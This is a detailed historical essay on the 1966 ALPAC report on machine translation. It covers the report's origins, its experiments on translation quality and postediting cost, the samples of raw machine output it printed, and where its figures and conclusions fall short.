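# The 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation: how it judged quality and cost, and what it did to the field

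## Why was a committee asked to judge machine translation in 1964?

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) was a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences that studied machine translation in 1964 and 1965. Three federal agencies had funded research in the field for about ten years, mostly in the hope of reading Soviet science in English, and they wanted advice on what to support next. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), has 34 pages of text and twenty appendices. The committee concluded that computers could not yet produce useful translations of scientific text without human help, that machine output corrected by hand cost more than freelance translation, and that the government had no shortage of translators. Federal funding for the field then largely ended. John Hutchins, the main historian of machine translation, calls the report's publication the best-known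 event in the field's history (Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*).

### Three ways of using a computer to translate

In the 1960s people used the words "machine translation" for several different arrangements.

ALPAC reprinted samples of raw output, the text exactly as the computer prints it, from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. Where the article mentions cells of different tissues, the US Air Force's system printed "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian word for cell also means cage and the word for tissue also means cloth. A system at a European laboratory in Italy translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets", which is close to the literal meaning.

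In postediting, a person corrects the raw output, usually with the original at hand. A posteditor would change "cages" back to "cells" and put the words into English order.

In machine-aided translation, a person translates with help from a computer. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, translators working from English underlined the technical terms they wanted to look up. An operator punched these onto cards, and the computer printed a glossary of German equivalents for that document.

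ALPAC defined machine translation as a process that yields useful text "without recourse to human translation or editing". By that definition, a service that employed posteditors was not doing machine translation, however much of the work the computer did. The committee could therefore write that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text, although an Air Force computer was translating a hundred thousand words a day. The definition was strict, but it matched what the field's founders had promised.

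### The demonstration of 7 January 1954

Machine translation research in the United States began with a memorandum that the mathematician Warren Weaver sent to some two hundred acquaintances in July 1949. The field stayed tiny for several years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hired in 1951 to study the subject, estimated that in 1952 the field had about three full-time workers worldwide and spent little more than $10,000.

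Léon Dostert came to the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in June 1952, as a sceptic. He had set up the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials and ran the Institute of Languages and Linguistics at Georgetown University. He left the conference convinced that the field needed a public trial, and he knew Thomas J. Watson, the head of IBM. The Georgetown linguist Paul Garvin devised the rules for the trial, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program (Hutchins 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

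The demonstration took place at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences, spelled in Latin letters, onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed an English translation of each within seconds. IBM reported in its press release, *701 Translator* (1954), that the computer translated more than sixty sentences.

The program had a dictionary of 250 items (word stems and endings) and six rules. Each item had at most two English equivalents and some numerical codes, which triggered the rules. IBM explained two cases. Russian puts "general" before "major" in the rank of major general, so the entry for "general" had the code 21 and the entry for "major" had the code 110. When the program reached a 110, it looked back for a 21, and if it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order. The second case was the preposition *o*, which can mean "about"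 or "of". Its code, 141, made the program check the preceding word for 241 or 242. The word for science, *nauka*, had the code 242, which selected the second meaning, so the computer printed "science of".

The program had no grammar in the usual sense. It did not distinguish nouns from verbs, and it could look only at neighbouring words. Michael Zarechnak, another Georgetown linguist, later pointed out that no sentence in the set contained a negative, asked a question or had a subordinate clause. Most were short statements about chemistry, built on a few patterns with different nouns in the slots, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "They produce starch out of potatoes". Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, lists 65 sentences from all the surviving sources, of which the newspapers and magazines of the time printed only twelve. Reporters liked the handful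 on general subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", but these were the least representative, since Garvin had written their dictionary entries specially for the occasion. The program really did produce the English, but the audience could not tell whether the method would work on a Russian text that nobody had chosen in advance.

Dostert told the audience that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other, and he called the event a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the Wright brothers' first flights. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" computers might be converting meaning between languages in important fields, and he estimated that a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general. In the New York Times article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic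 translator*, Plumb (1954) saw "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store. Few reporters mentioned that, according to IBM's release, even this small sample had needed two and a half times as many instructions as a simulation of a guided missile's flight.

Georgetown had no official support for further work until June 1956, by which time a Soviet group had a prototype that followed the American design in many respects. The first grant was $100,000, with $35,000 from the National Science Foundation and $65,000 from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). ALPAC's list of grants puts Georgetown's total up to 1963 at about $1.73 million, all but about $107,000 of it from the CIA. (A note in the list gives the CIA funds that went through the Foundation as $205,000, but the three entries add up to $305,000.) The enlarged Georgetown group studied the coding of the 1954 program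 for a few months and then abandoned it.

Other groups grew as well. Bar-Hillel estimated that by 1958 about 150 people in the United States worked on machine translation full or part time, at a cost of about $1.5 million a year. ALPAC counted about $20 million in federal spending over the decade. Hutchins thinks the demonstration made good automatic translation seem closer than it was, and that the sponsors funded research more freely, and with fewer questions, than they should have.

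### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

The best-known attack on those hopes came from Bar-Hillel, who worked in the field himself. In late 1958 he visited nearly all the American research centres, and he published his survey as *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). It criticized the pursuit of what he called fully automatic high quality translation. "Fully automatic" meant that no person edits the text, and "high quality" meant the standard of an average qualified translator, mistakes included.

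Bar-Hillel made the argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." The English word "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most languages has to choose between them. Any reader picks the playpen at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do so.

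Weaver had suggested in his memorandum that enough words on either side of an ambiguous word would determine its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds only for intelligent readers. They can rule out the writing pen from their knowledge of how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, but not from the words of the story alone. He added a pair of sentences to show how word association fails. A program that learns to choose the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", because inkstands are associated with writing, will wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen".

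Bar-Hillel's colleagues first asked why the machine should not be given this knowledge. He answered that this would mean supplying it with a universal encyclopedia, which was "utterly chimerical". People know an endless number of facts. Someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing each one, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

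Bar-Hillel allowed that such sentences might be rare in scientific writing and that a whole article might contain none. But he argued that if they turn up even sometimes, anyone who promises a human translator's quality must employ a posteditor to catch them. He also warned against reading too much into early progress. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three options each, only 81 renderings (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) remain, and the work looks nearly done. He thought that the remainder would take many times the effort already spent, and that a few percent would never be achieved.

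A small test from the time suggests that Bar-Hillel's example is a little less clear-cut than he made it. For *Human Translateability Test*, Ellis (1959) read the sentence about the box, and a matching one about the inkstand, to eight British and American listeners without the surrounding story. They were puzzled. One said that an inkstand could not possibly be in a pen, and another asked whether it was a pig-pen. Knowing the sizes of the objects made them doubt that "pen" meant a writing tool, as Bar-Hillel would have expected, but it did not by itself lead them straight to the playpen.

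The weak step in Bar-Hillel's argument is the one about the encyclopedia. He observed that nobody in 1960 knew how to build a machine that could hold and use enough knowledge of the world, but in places he wrote as if he had shown the goal to be unattainable "altogether". Hutchins (2001), in *Machine translation over fifty years*, notes that later work in artificial intelligence showed his pessimism was not completely justified. Still, the argument was very influential at the time.

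Bar-Hillel's practical advice, which people who cite his pen example often leave out, was fairly hopeful. He thought that commercial centres where a machine and a posteditor shared the work had a serious chance of opening within a few years. He also thought researchers could reasonably either keep full automation as an ideal, for the theoretical insight it might yield, or drop it and build something useful soon. Groups that pursued both aims with the same methods would, in his view, waste effort, time and money.

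### Two services, three sponsors

By 1964 two machine translation systems were in full operation. The larger belonged to the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD) at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Gilbert King and his colleagues at IBM had built it around a very large Russian-English dictionary on a photographic disc, and it relied far more on looking up words and phrases than on grammatical analysis. It became fully operational in February 1964 and averaged 103,146 Russian words per working day from June to September. Operators typed in the Russian, the machine produced rough English, posteditors corrected it, and other staff assembled the final document with its figures and equations.

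The second was the Georgetown system, which Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, installed at its research centre in Ispra, Italy, in 1963, and the US Atomic Energy Commission installed in 1964. By 1963 it bore little resemblance to the 1954 program. It analysed the forms of words, then agreement within phrases, then subjects and predicates. Yet when the Georgetown project tried to produce usable translations in 1962, three years after Dostert's five years had run out, it had to resort to posteditors. According to ALPAC, the postedited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

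The three sponsors, the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, had formed a Joint Automatic Language Processing Group to coordinate their programmes, and the group soon wanted independent technical advice. In October 1963 the Foundation's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on behalf of all three. ALPAC's preface gives coordination as the reason. Hutchins puts more weight on disappointment with the results of the decade after 1954, and the two explanations are broadly compatible. The committee met many strong and conflicting opinions about the promise of machine translation, as the Academy's president, Frederick Seitz, had warned it would.

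### The committee and its two grounds

John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, which first met in April 1964. The other members were the psychologist John B. Carroll and the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger, both of Harvard, David Hays of the RAND Corporation, Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and the linguist Charles Hockett of Cornell. Hockett resigned in December 1964, and another linguist, Eric Hamp of Chicago, joined in February 1965.

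Hays and Oettinger were former machine translation researchers. Hays had worked on RAND's studies of Russian physics texts, and Oettinger had written the first doctoral thesis in the field and led the Harvard project. Hutchins describes both as disillusioned and no longer active by the time the committee met. Their experience made the panel hard to mislead about how the systems worked, though they may also have brought their disappointment to its work. Their break with the field was not complete, since ALPAC's list of grants for machine translation research includes $240,500 to Harvard dated 25 June 1964, two months after the committee's first meeting.

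No member of the committee was a professional translator or ran a translation service. It heard such people as witnesses, along with King, Garvin and others who had built systems. Its witness list includes two consultants from Arthur D. Little, the firm that had studied the Air Force's operation, but not Bar-Hillel or anyone from the FTD itself.

Pierce submitted the report on 20 August 1965. The Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy reviewed it the following March, and it came out in November 1966. Much of its evidence dates from 1964, about two years before publication. The Air Force figures, for instance, cover a service that had been fully operational for four to seven months.

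The committee decided early on that support for research in automatic language processing could be justified on either of two grounds. The first was that the field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the sponsoring agency's mission. The second was that the research offered "a clear promise of effecting early cost reductions", of substantially improving performance, or of meeting an operational need. ALPAC judged machine translation on the second ground because the sponsors' motive for much of the work had been practical.

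That was a fair reading of what Dostert had promised and what the Air Force was paying for. It fitted the National Science Foundation less well. The Foundation usually funded basic science, and it had provided about a third of the money on ALPAC's list. The committee also kept the first ground. It recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, "as science", whether or not it had any foreseeable use in translation. Machine translation, Hays's and Oettinger's old field, thus faced a different test from the linguistics that had grown out of it, although the same people had often done both.

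The choice of a practical test largely determined what the committee went on to ask. Because the test included the word "early", a system that might be good in fifteen years did not count. The test also meant comparing machines with freelance translators at the going rate, so the committee devoted the first half of its report to translators' pay and the supply of and demand for translations in the US government before turning to machine translation. Finally, someone had to decide whether a translation was good enough for its reader. The committee found that the government "has no reliable way to measure the quality of translation", so Carroll designed an experiment to measure it.

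## How did the committee measure the quality of raw machine output, and what did it find?

### Two qualities and two scales

Readers want a translation to make sense in English and to keep the author's meaning. Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, called these two qualities intelligibility and fidelity. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, still used this division for a US defence programme, under the names fluency and adequacy. A translation can have one quality without the other. For example, a translator who misreads a Russian sentence may write a clear English one that contradicts it.

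Intelligibility was the simpler of the two to rate, because the rater needed only the translation. Carroll measured fidelity indirectly. The rater read the translated sentence, then the original, and rated how much the original added to what he had already understood. Carroll called this the original's informativeness. A high informativeness score therefore means a bad translation. The table paraphrases both scales.

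| Score | Intelligibility of the translation | Informativeness of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Reads like ordinary text | Makes all the difference, or reverses the meaning |
| 8 | Clear, with minor slips that are easy to correct | Clarifies the meaning a great deal |
| 7 | Generally clear, but in poorer style | (between 6 and 8) |
| 6 | General idea clear almost at once, though bad wording interferes | Puts the reader on the right track |
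| 5 | General idea clear only after considerable study | (between 4 and 6) |
| 4 | More unintelligible than intelligible | Adds something about sentence structure, corrects minor errors |
| 3 | Reads like nonsense, but the reader can guess at the idea | Corrects one or two words |
| 2 | Almost hopeless, even after study | Adds no meaning, only confidence |
| 1 | Hopeless | Adds nothing |
| 0 | (not used) | Contains less than the translation |

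To build the scales, Carroll sorted about two hundred translated sentences into nine piles, spaced so that the steps between them seemed equal, and then wrote a description of each pile. He conceded that the steps on the intelligibility scale depend on style and word choice near the top and on grammar near the bottom. He argued that a single scale was still justified because raters could use it consistently.

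### 144 sentences in six versions

The sponsoring agencies had arranged for several translations of one Russian book, *Machine and Thought*, a 1960 Soviet work on cybernetics. Six of these were complete. Three were by human translators, of which one was published and supposedly careful, and two were done quickly, apparently by dictating at sight. The remaining three came from computer programs, which Carroll identified only as A, B and C. Hutchins presumes that these were the systems whose samples ALPAC printed, but ALPAC printed samples from four systems, and neither text identifies the Air Force system's score.

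Carroll removed sentences that contained mathematical formulas or tables, or that a translator had carelessly skipped, then drew 36 at random from each of four passages, 144 in all. He found blemishes and some misleading renderings in the published translation, so Joseph Van Campen and Charles Townsend of Harvard's Slavic department made a seventh translation as the standard for comparison.

A rater who had already read a good version of a sentence would find a bad version of it easy to follow. Carroll therefore divided the 864 translated sentences, six versions of each of 144 sentences, into six sets that each contained every sentence once. He rotated the versions from set to set, so a sentence that appeared in the careful human version in one set appeared in program A's version in another. Each rater worked through one set in random order, which included 24 sentences from each translation.

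Eighteen of the raters knew no Russian and judged fidelity against the standard English translation. They were third-year Harvard students, all honours majors in science or mathematics, who had scored 700 or more on the verbal part of the US college entrance test. The other eighteen read scientific Russian well and compared each translated sentence with the Russian original. Three raters from each group rated each set, so each translation's average among the raters without Russian is based on 432 judgments (144 sentences × 3 raters).

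Raters trained for an hour on thirty practice sentences and then had three sessions of about ninety minutes each. They timed themselves with a stopwatch, recording in seconds how long they took to read each sentence and rate its intelligibility. Carroll told them that machines had made some of the translations, but not which ones.

### The scores

On the nine-point scale of intelligibility, the raters who knew no Russian gave the careful human translation an average of 8.30. They gave the two quick human translations 8.21 and 7.36, and the three machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Every human translation scored higher than every machine translation, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in a hundred times.

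A score of 5 means that a reader gets the general idea of a sentence "only after considerable study", but is then fairly confident of having understood it. Bad word choice, "grotesque" word order and untranslated words are "mainly 'noise' through which the main idea is still perceptible". In the body of its report, ALPAC similarly described the raw output as "decipherable for the most part", sometimes misleading or wrong, and "slow and painful reading".

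Stopwatch timings supported the ratings. Machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to read and rate as human translations, and the committee later used this figure in its cost formula. The average times also rose in a nearly straight line as the average scores fell, which Carroll took as evidence that the steps on his scales were equal.

The six translations ranked in almost exactly the same order on fidelity as on intelligibility. Carroll concluded that for practical purposes an evaluator could rely on clever readers' intelligibility ratings alone, though he advised collecting both in case a translator or program produced clear but inaccurate text. He estimated that rating 36 sentences, with three raters for each, would give a translation's score a standard error of about 0.17 points, which he thought was precise enough to distinguish human from machine translation "for a long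 time to come".

The raters who knew Russian found all six translations a little more intelligible than the other raters did, probably because they recognized Russian idioms and word order in the English, but they spent longer on them. Carroll gave more weight to the raters who didn't know Russian, since people who ask for translations seldom know the language.

A translator dictating at speed scored 8.21, almost as high as the published translation's 8.30, and the difference was not statistically significant. The natural comparison for the machines was therefore quick human translation, which was already good. Program C, which had the lowest score, was an early attempt, so the average of the three machine scores somewhat understates what the better programs could do.

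### Where single sentences overlapped

Scores for single sentences varied far more in the machine translations than in the human ones, and some machine sentences outscored some human ones. For example, one sentence in the book means "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton." Program A printed "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", and one of the quick human translators dictated "However, far from each machine is called an automatic machine". Raters without Russian gave the program's version 7.00 for intelligibility and the translator's 7.33, but raters who knew Russian gave the program's version 8.00 and the translator's only 4.00.

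The careful human translator rendered the sentence as "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton." This is good English and scored 8.33 for intelligibility, but it says that no machine comes close to being an automaton, when the author meant that some machines are automata and some are not. The raters without Russian noticed the error once they saw the standard translation. They scored the original's informativeness at 5.67 relative to this version and 2.00 relative to program A's, which was less elegant but more accurate.

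The reverse was more common. Another sentence was about what degree of automation allows us to call a mechanism an automaton. Program C's translation began "Any/which/some/what degree/power of the automation", and raters who knew no Russian took nearly 25 seconds to read the sentence, compared with six to eight seconds for the three human translations. They read program B's clumsy but complete version in 11 seconds and rated its intelligibility at only 5.33, but they had understood it correctly, because they found that the standard translation added nothing.

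Carroll concluded that an evaluator must sample many sentences. The spread is also a reason for caution in generalizing from his averages. They were very reliable within this book, and the four passages, which ranged from logic to the origins of cybernetics, did not differ significantly. But *Machine and Thought* is a discursive work about computers and minds, while the government mostly wanted journal articles in the natural sciences. Three programs are also a small sample of a field with more than a dozen research groups, and Carroll limited his conclusion to "the six particular translations" he had tested.

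### What isolating the sentences did to the scores

Carroll had raters judge sentences one at a time in random order. He knew that nobody reads a scientific article this way, but he argued that a sentence should convey at least its core meaning on its own. He also mixed good and bad translations so that each rater would see the whole range of quality and use the whole scale. He expected the method's drawbacks to even out.

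An experiment at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where ALPAC's chairman worked, suggests that they did not. Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, asked technical staff whether sentences from a Russian electrical engineering journal were clear, unclear or meaningless. The machine versions came from an IBM program, with a few leftover Russian words replaced and misprints corrected. She presented the same sixty sentences in three ways, and the table gives the share of judgments that were "clear".

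| How readers saw the sentences | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| In their paragraphs | 79% | 68% |
| One at a time, with only one kind of translation | 77% | 49% |
| One at a time, with both kinds mixed | 91% | 39% |

In running text, the machine translations were 11 points behind the human ones. When Pfafflin took the sentences out of their paragraphs, the gap grew to 28 points, because readers had used the context to resolve ambiguities in the machine sentences but had not needed it for the human ones. Mixing machine and human sentences widened the gap to 52 points, because the contrast made the machine sentences look worse and the human ones look better.

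Carroll used the design in the last row, which probably made raw output look worse, relative to human translation, than it would to someone reading a whole article. The size of this effect in his experiment is uncertain, because his nine written descriptions may have kept raters' standards steadier than three one-word labels could, and because Pfafflin had only 24 people judging sentences in context. His ranking of human translation above machine output is not in doubt, since the machine came second in all three of Pfafflin's arrangements.

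ALPAC's appendix cites Pfafflin's paper, but only in a list of earlier methods that were too laborious, arbitrary or unreliable for general use. Carroll objected in particular that someone has to write a new comprehension test for each text, and that some tests will be harder than others. That is a sound objection to using Pfafflin's method as a standard measure, but it does not affect her finding about context.

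### Tests of what readers understood

Carroll's raters judged sentences, but nobody tested what they had learned from them. For evidence of what readers learned, the body of ALPAC's report relied on another experiment, which the American Institutes for Research, a private research organization, had carried out for the Air Force. ALPAC worked from a preliminary report of June 1965. The full account is Orr and Small (1967), *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents*.

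Orr and Small used 37 complete journal articles in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering, about 20,000 words in each field. They prepared each article in three forms: a checked human translation, raw output from the FTD's system, and the same output after the division's posteditors had corrected it. The readers were 384 advanced graduate students in the three fields. Each read one third of the articles in each form and answered multiple-choice questions printed opposite the text, with the articles open in front of them. A bell rang every ten minutes, and the students circled the question they had reached, which measured their speed.

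| Field | Form of translation | Correct answers | Correct answers per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Human | 83.6% | 7.47 |
| | Postedited | 81.0% | 6.49 |
| | Raw | 75.6% | 5.30 |
| Earth sciences | Human | 79.5% | 7.25 |
| | Postedited | 75.8% | 6.13 |
| | Raw | 67.1% | 4.91 |
| Electrical engineering | Human | 63.0% | 4.60 |
| | Postedited | 60.6% | 4.30 |
| | Raw | 52.2% | 3.36 |

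ALPAC left out electrical engineering and summarized the other two fields in percentages. It wrote that in physics, a reader of raw output was 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than a reader of human translation, and had "a comprehension level 29 percent lower". For the earth sciences, the corresponding figures were 16, 21 and 25 percent.

The students took an average of 8.66 ten-minute periods to complete a third of the physics test with human translation and 11.02 with raw machine output. That is 27 percent more time, or a speed 21 percent lower (8.66 ÷ 11.02 = 0.79). ALPAC reported the loss of speed, so anyone who reads "21 percent slower" as 21 percent more time will underestimate the delay.

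The "comprehension level" is more misleading. It matches the last column of the table, the number of correct answers per ten minutes, which Orr and Small called accuracy rate or efficiency. This measure already includes the losses in accuracy and speed, because a reader with 90 percent of the accuracy and 79 percent of the speed gets about 71 percent as many correct answers in the same time. The students answered 75.6 percent of the questions correctly instead of 83.6 percent and took longer, which does not mean they understood 29 percent less physics.

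The same multiplication reveals an error in ALPAC's figures for the earth sciences. For raw output, ALPAC's own accuracy and speed figures imply a loss of about 34 percent (0.84 × 0.79 = 0.66), and the published means give 32 percent, but ALPAC printed 25 percent. For postedited output, the implied loss is about 15 percent, but ALPAC printed 23 percent. Either the preliminary report or ALPAC's copy of it was wrong. The error made raw output look almost as good as postedited output, when it was clearly worse.

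Orr and Small drew a more favourable conclusion than the committee did. They called raw output "surprisingly good" and well worth considering in the right circumstances, and they wondered whether training people to read it might be cheaper than postediting. They also found many typing mistakes in the Russian text that operators had fed to the computer, including 432 misspelt words in electrical engineering alone, and thought that fixing these and some gaps in the dictionary would raise the scores. ALPAC quoted the losses without any such judgment. However, a student who guesses on a four-choice question is right a quarter of the time, so guessing raised the scores for all three forms, and the true gap in what readers learned was wider than the gap in marks.

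Pfafflin had allowed for guessing in her comprehension test. Engineers who had read nothing answered 14.6 of her 41 questions correctly, while readers of the human translations answered 32.7 and readers of the machine translations 28.4. Readers of the raw output therefore learned about three quarters as much as readers of the human translations (13.8 questions above the baseline against 18.1). When she let a second group look back at the text while answering, the scores were 34.1 for human translation and 32.2 for machine translation, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Readers also got used to the machine's English, spending 5.1 minutes on their first machine passage and 3.8 on their fourth, while their time on human passages stayed at about 3.7.

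The results of the three studies can be reconciled. Raw output contained most of the information, but readers needed more effort to understand it. They took about 15 percent longer with Orr and Small's electrical engineering articles, about a quarter longer in Pfafflin's test and in Orr and Small's other two fields, and twice as long in Carroll's experiment. Orr and Small's times include answering questions, which understates the effect of bad English, and Carroll's come from isolated sentences, which overstates it.

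None of these tests showed whether readers got what they needed, though ALPAC itself insisted that quality "must be adequate to the needs of the requester". A chemist checking whether a Russian article concerns his own compound needs much less from a translation than one who wants to repeat the experiment. Pfafflin came closest to asking about this. Of 43 of her readers, 10 percent called the machine translations adequate in themselves, 4 percent called them useless, and 86 percent thought them good enough for deciding whether to request a better one. The committee did not test raw output for that purpose or report her result.

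### Cages, onions and gray-fineness

The samples from the space-biology article were probably the most persuasive evidence for readers in 1966. ALPAC printed them over four pages and called them typical of recent output. The four systems failed in different ways.

The Bunker-Ramo Corporation's program printed several English words whenever it could not choose between them. Its output listed "onion/bow" among the seeds of higher plants, because the Russian *luk* means both, and referred to scientists from countries "of the world/peace", because *mir* means both. It also included the phrase "is/eat basis to hope". A biologist would immediately choose "onion" because the list also includes wheat, peas and carrots, but the program had no information about seeds to help it choose. Bar-Hillel had illustrated the same problem with his example of the box in the pen.

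Peter Toma founded Computer Concepts after he left the Georgetown project. The company's program left unknown words in Russian, spelled in Latin capitals. Its output lists the experimental animals as "dogs, meeth, rats, sea SVINKI", where "meeth" means mice and "sea SVINKI" means guinea pigs. The Euratom version also left many words in Russian, including the word for rats.

The FTD system usually chose one English word and kept the Russian order, as in "In these ESKPERIMENTAKH were used mammals". It left out most articles, because Russian has none. Many of its sentences are ugly but clear, such as one saying that the astronauts' radiation doses "are so small that cannot render harmful influence on organism of person". Its worst errors were wrong choices presented as if they were certain. It translated "serotonin" as "gray-fineness", apparently because it split a word it did not know into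 the Russian for gray and the Russian for fineness. In Computer Concepts' version, a reader could lose the meaning altogether. A phrase about the absence of heightened solar activity became "in the absence that was raised by", followed by a word in Russian.

An appendix to ALPAC's report gives counts of errors in raw machine output from two groups, which classified posteditors' corrections. IBM's researchers examined four machine-translated articles. In the first three, posteditors made 714 corrections in about 4,100 words, or roughly one for every six words, and just over half concerned words with multiple meanings. The fourth article had 538 corrections, mostly classed as miscellaneous, in about 1,600 words. It is hard to compare with the others because its word count included every digit and symbol in its formulas.

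The consultants at Arthur D. Little counted 7,573 corrections in about 200 pages of the FTD's output. Missing words accounted for 35 percent of the corrections, and more than half of these were articles. Wrong words accounted for 26 percent, word order for 13 percent, places where the machine had offered a choice for 12 percent, and untranslated Russian for only about 4 percent. The rest involved symbols, unnecessary words, and phrases that the program had failed to interpret.

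The counts do not fit ALPAC's own impression very well. The committee wrote that, subjectively, much of the trouble seemed to come from unnatural constructions and word order, with odd or multiple translations of single words as a further nuisance. In both counts, however, posteditors corrected words far more often than word order. The two views may still be compatible, because a misplaced verb, which can spoil a long sentence, and a missing "the", which hardly bothers readers, each count as one correction. The counts therefore measure the posteditor's work better than the reader's difficulty.

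### The comparison with 1954

Directly after the samples, ALPAC printed eleven sentences from the Georgetown-IBM demonstration of 1954, among them "TNT is produced from coal." It called the comparison "instructive" because the 1954 sentences were "more readable than the later ones".

Hutchins calls this comparison perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method. The four later systems were meant for general use, and they translated an article whose vocabulary nobody had added to their dictionaries in advance. The 1954 program was built only to translate a small set of sentences written for it. ALPAC also did not mention that only the FTD and Euratom systems were in full operation and that the other two were experimental prototypes.

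The committee would probably have answered that this contrast was its point. It had described the 1954 text as "simple, or selected" and called early results of that kind "deceptively encouraging". In a footnote it acknowledged that several experiments had produced excellent output from such text, but dismissed this as having no practical and only limited theoretical significance. Government readers needed translations of whatever Soviet scientists had just published, including any new words. An unprepared article was so a realistic test, although a working service would have added missing words to its dictionary over time, and fewer Russian words would have been left in capitals. Better dictionaries would have done much less to correct the wrong word choices and the word order.

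The comparison was a fair warning against trusting demonstrations, but it was worthless as a measure of progress because the two sets of translations had different source texts. A proper comparison would have run the space-biology article through the 1954 program, whose 250 dictionary entries would have covered very little of it. The report's sentence about readability, together with its count of $20 million spent over the same ten years, made it easy to conclude that machine translation had gone backwards, but nothing in the committee's evidence supported that.

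## Was edited machine output worse value than human translation?

ALPAC's definition of machine translation excluded the Air Force's postedited service, but the government was paying for it, so the committee had to decide whether a computer and a posteditor together gave better value than a human translator alone. Most of its figures on price and delay come from a study of the FTD that the consultants Arthur D. Little finished in May 1965. The committee itself ran two small studies on the labour of postediting and the quality of the finished text.

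### Twenty-three translators

Postediting saves labour only if a posteditor works faster than a translator. To compare the two, the committee asked translators to translate 1,135 words of Russian from *Machine and Thought*, the book Carroll had used, and to postedit a machine translation of another 765 words from it. Twenty-three people replied and timed themselves. Eleven worked on contract for the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government agency that passed documents to specialists who translated part-time at home. Six were full-time government translators, three worked for commercial agencies, and three taught Russian at the Defense Language Institute.

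The translators averaged 8.7 words a minute at both postediting and translating. Their opinions of the work corresponded to their speed: eight found postediting harder, six found it about the same, eight found it easier, and one was between "easier" and "the same".

| Opinion of postediting | Translators | Average translating speed (words a minute) | Average postediting speed (words a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
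| Harder than translating | 8 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| About the same | 6 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Easier than translating | 8 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

ALPAC also grouped the translators by speed. It calculated that the four fastest lost 34 percent of their output when they postedited and that the four slowest gained 37 percent. The second figure is too low. The four slowest had a combined speed of 21.4 words a minute when translating and 34.0 when postediting, a gain of 59 percent. Dividing the 12.6-word increase by the postediting speed instead of the translating speed gives the committee's 37 percent. The four fastest fell from 65.4 to 41.8 words a minute, a loss of 36 percent rather than 34.

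Part of the contrast between fast and slow translators is probably an artefact, because the committee ranked them by their time on a single excerpt. Anyone who happened to translate that excerpt slowly was likely to look better on the next task. Everyone also translated one excerpt and postedited another, the same two in every case, so any difference in difficulty between them would have shifted all the results in the same direction. The translating speeds leave out the time that ten of the translators spent editing their own drafts, which added 365 minutes to 1,697, or about a fifth. The questionnaire also covered a second edit of the postedited text, but the committee did not publish the answers.

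The trial may not have represented the Air Force's system either. ALPAC did not name the program that produced the output. Translators complained of twisted syntax and too many alternative words. The second complaint fits the Bunker-Ramo program better than the FTD's, which usually chose one word. On the other hand, some experienced posteditors said the Russian was typed more carefully than they were used to.

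The evidence that posteditors had to know Russian is fairly solid. Only one of the 23 seldom had to look at the Russian text, and eight said they almost had to translate it to correct the machine's version. The machine therefore could not replace people who knew Russian.

Eleven of the twenty translators who answered a question about pay said they would postedit regularly for less than their translating rate, and six would have accepted half that rate or less. The committee found this odd and suggested that the translators either did not value their time highly or had exaggerated how long postediting took. But if they really would have worked at those rates, an agency could have paid much less for the same number of corrected words.

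### What reached the main text

In the body of its report, the committee wrote that the difficulty and cost of postediting were hard to assess. It said an "initial reaction" was apt to be like that of Robert Beyer, a translator who had described his experience in *Physics Today*, and quoted him at length. Beyer had spent "at least as much time in editing" as a full translation would have taken, and he compared the machine's English to pidgin. About its own trial, the committee wrote only that postediting had taken as long as translating and, with an exclamation mark, that people would nevertheless accept lower pay for postediting.

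The main text omits that the translators were evenly divided and that the slower ones worked faster with the machine's help. Hutchins calls the trial inconclusive and criticizes the committee for emphasizing its negative side, which seems fair. Pierce had already used the Beyer quotation in an earlier draft, *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing* (1965), and wrote there that postediting took "longer" than translation. The final version corrected that to "as long as" and left the rest of the passage almost unchanged.

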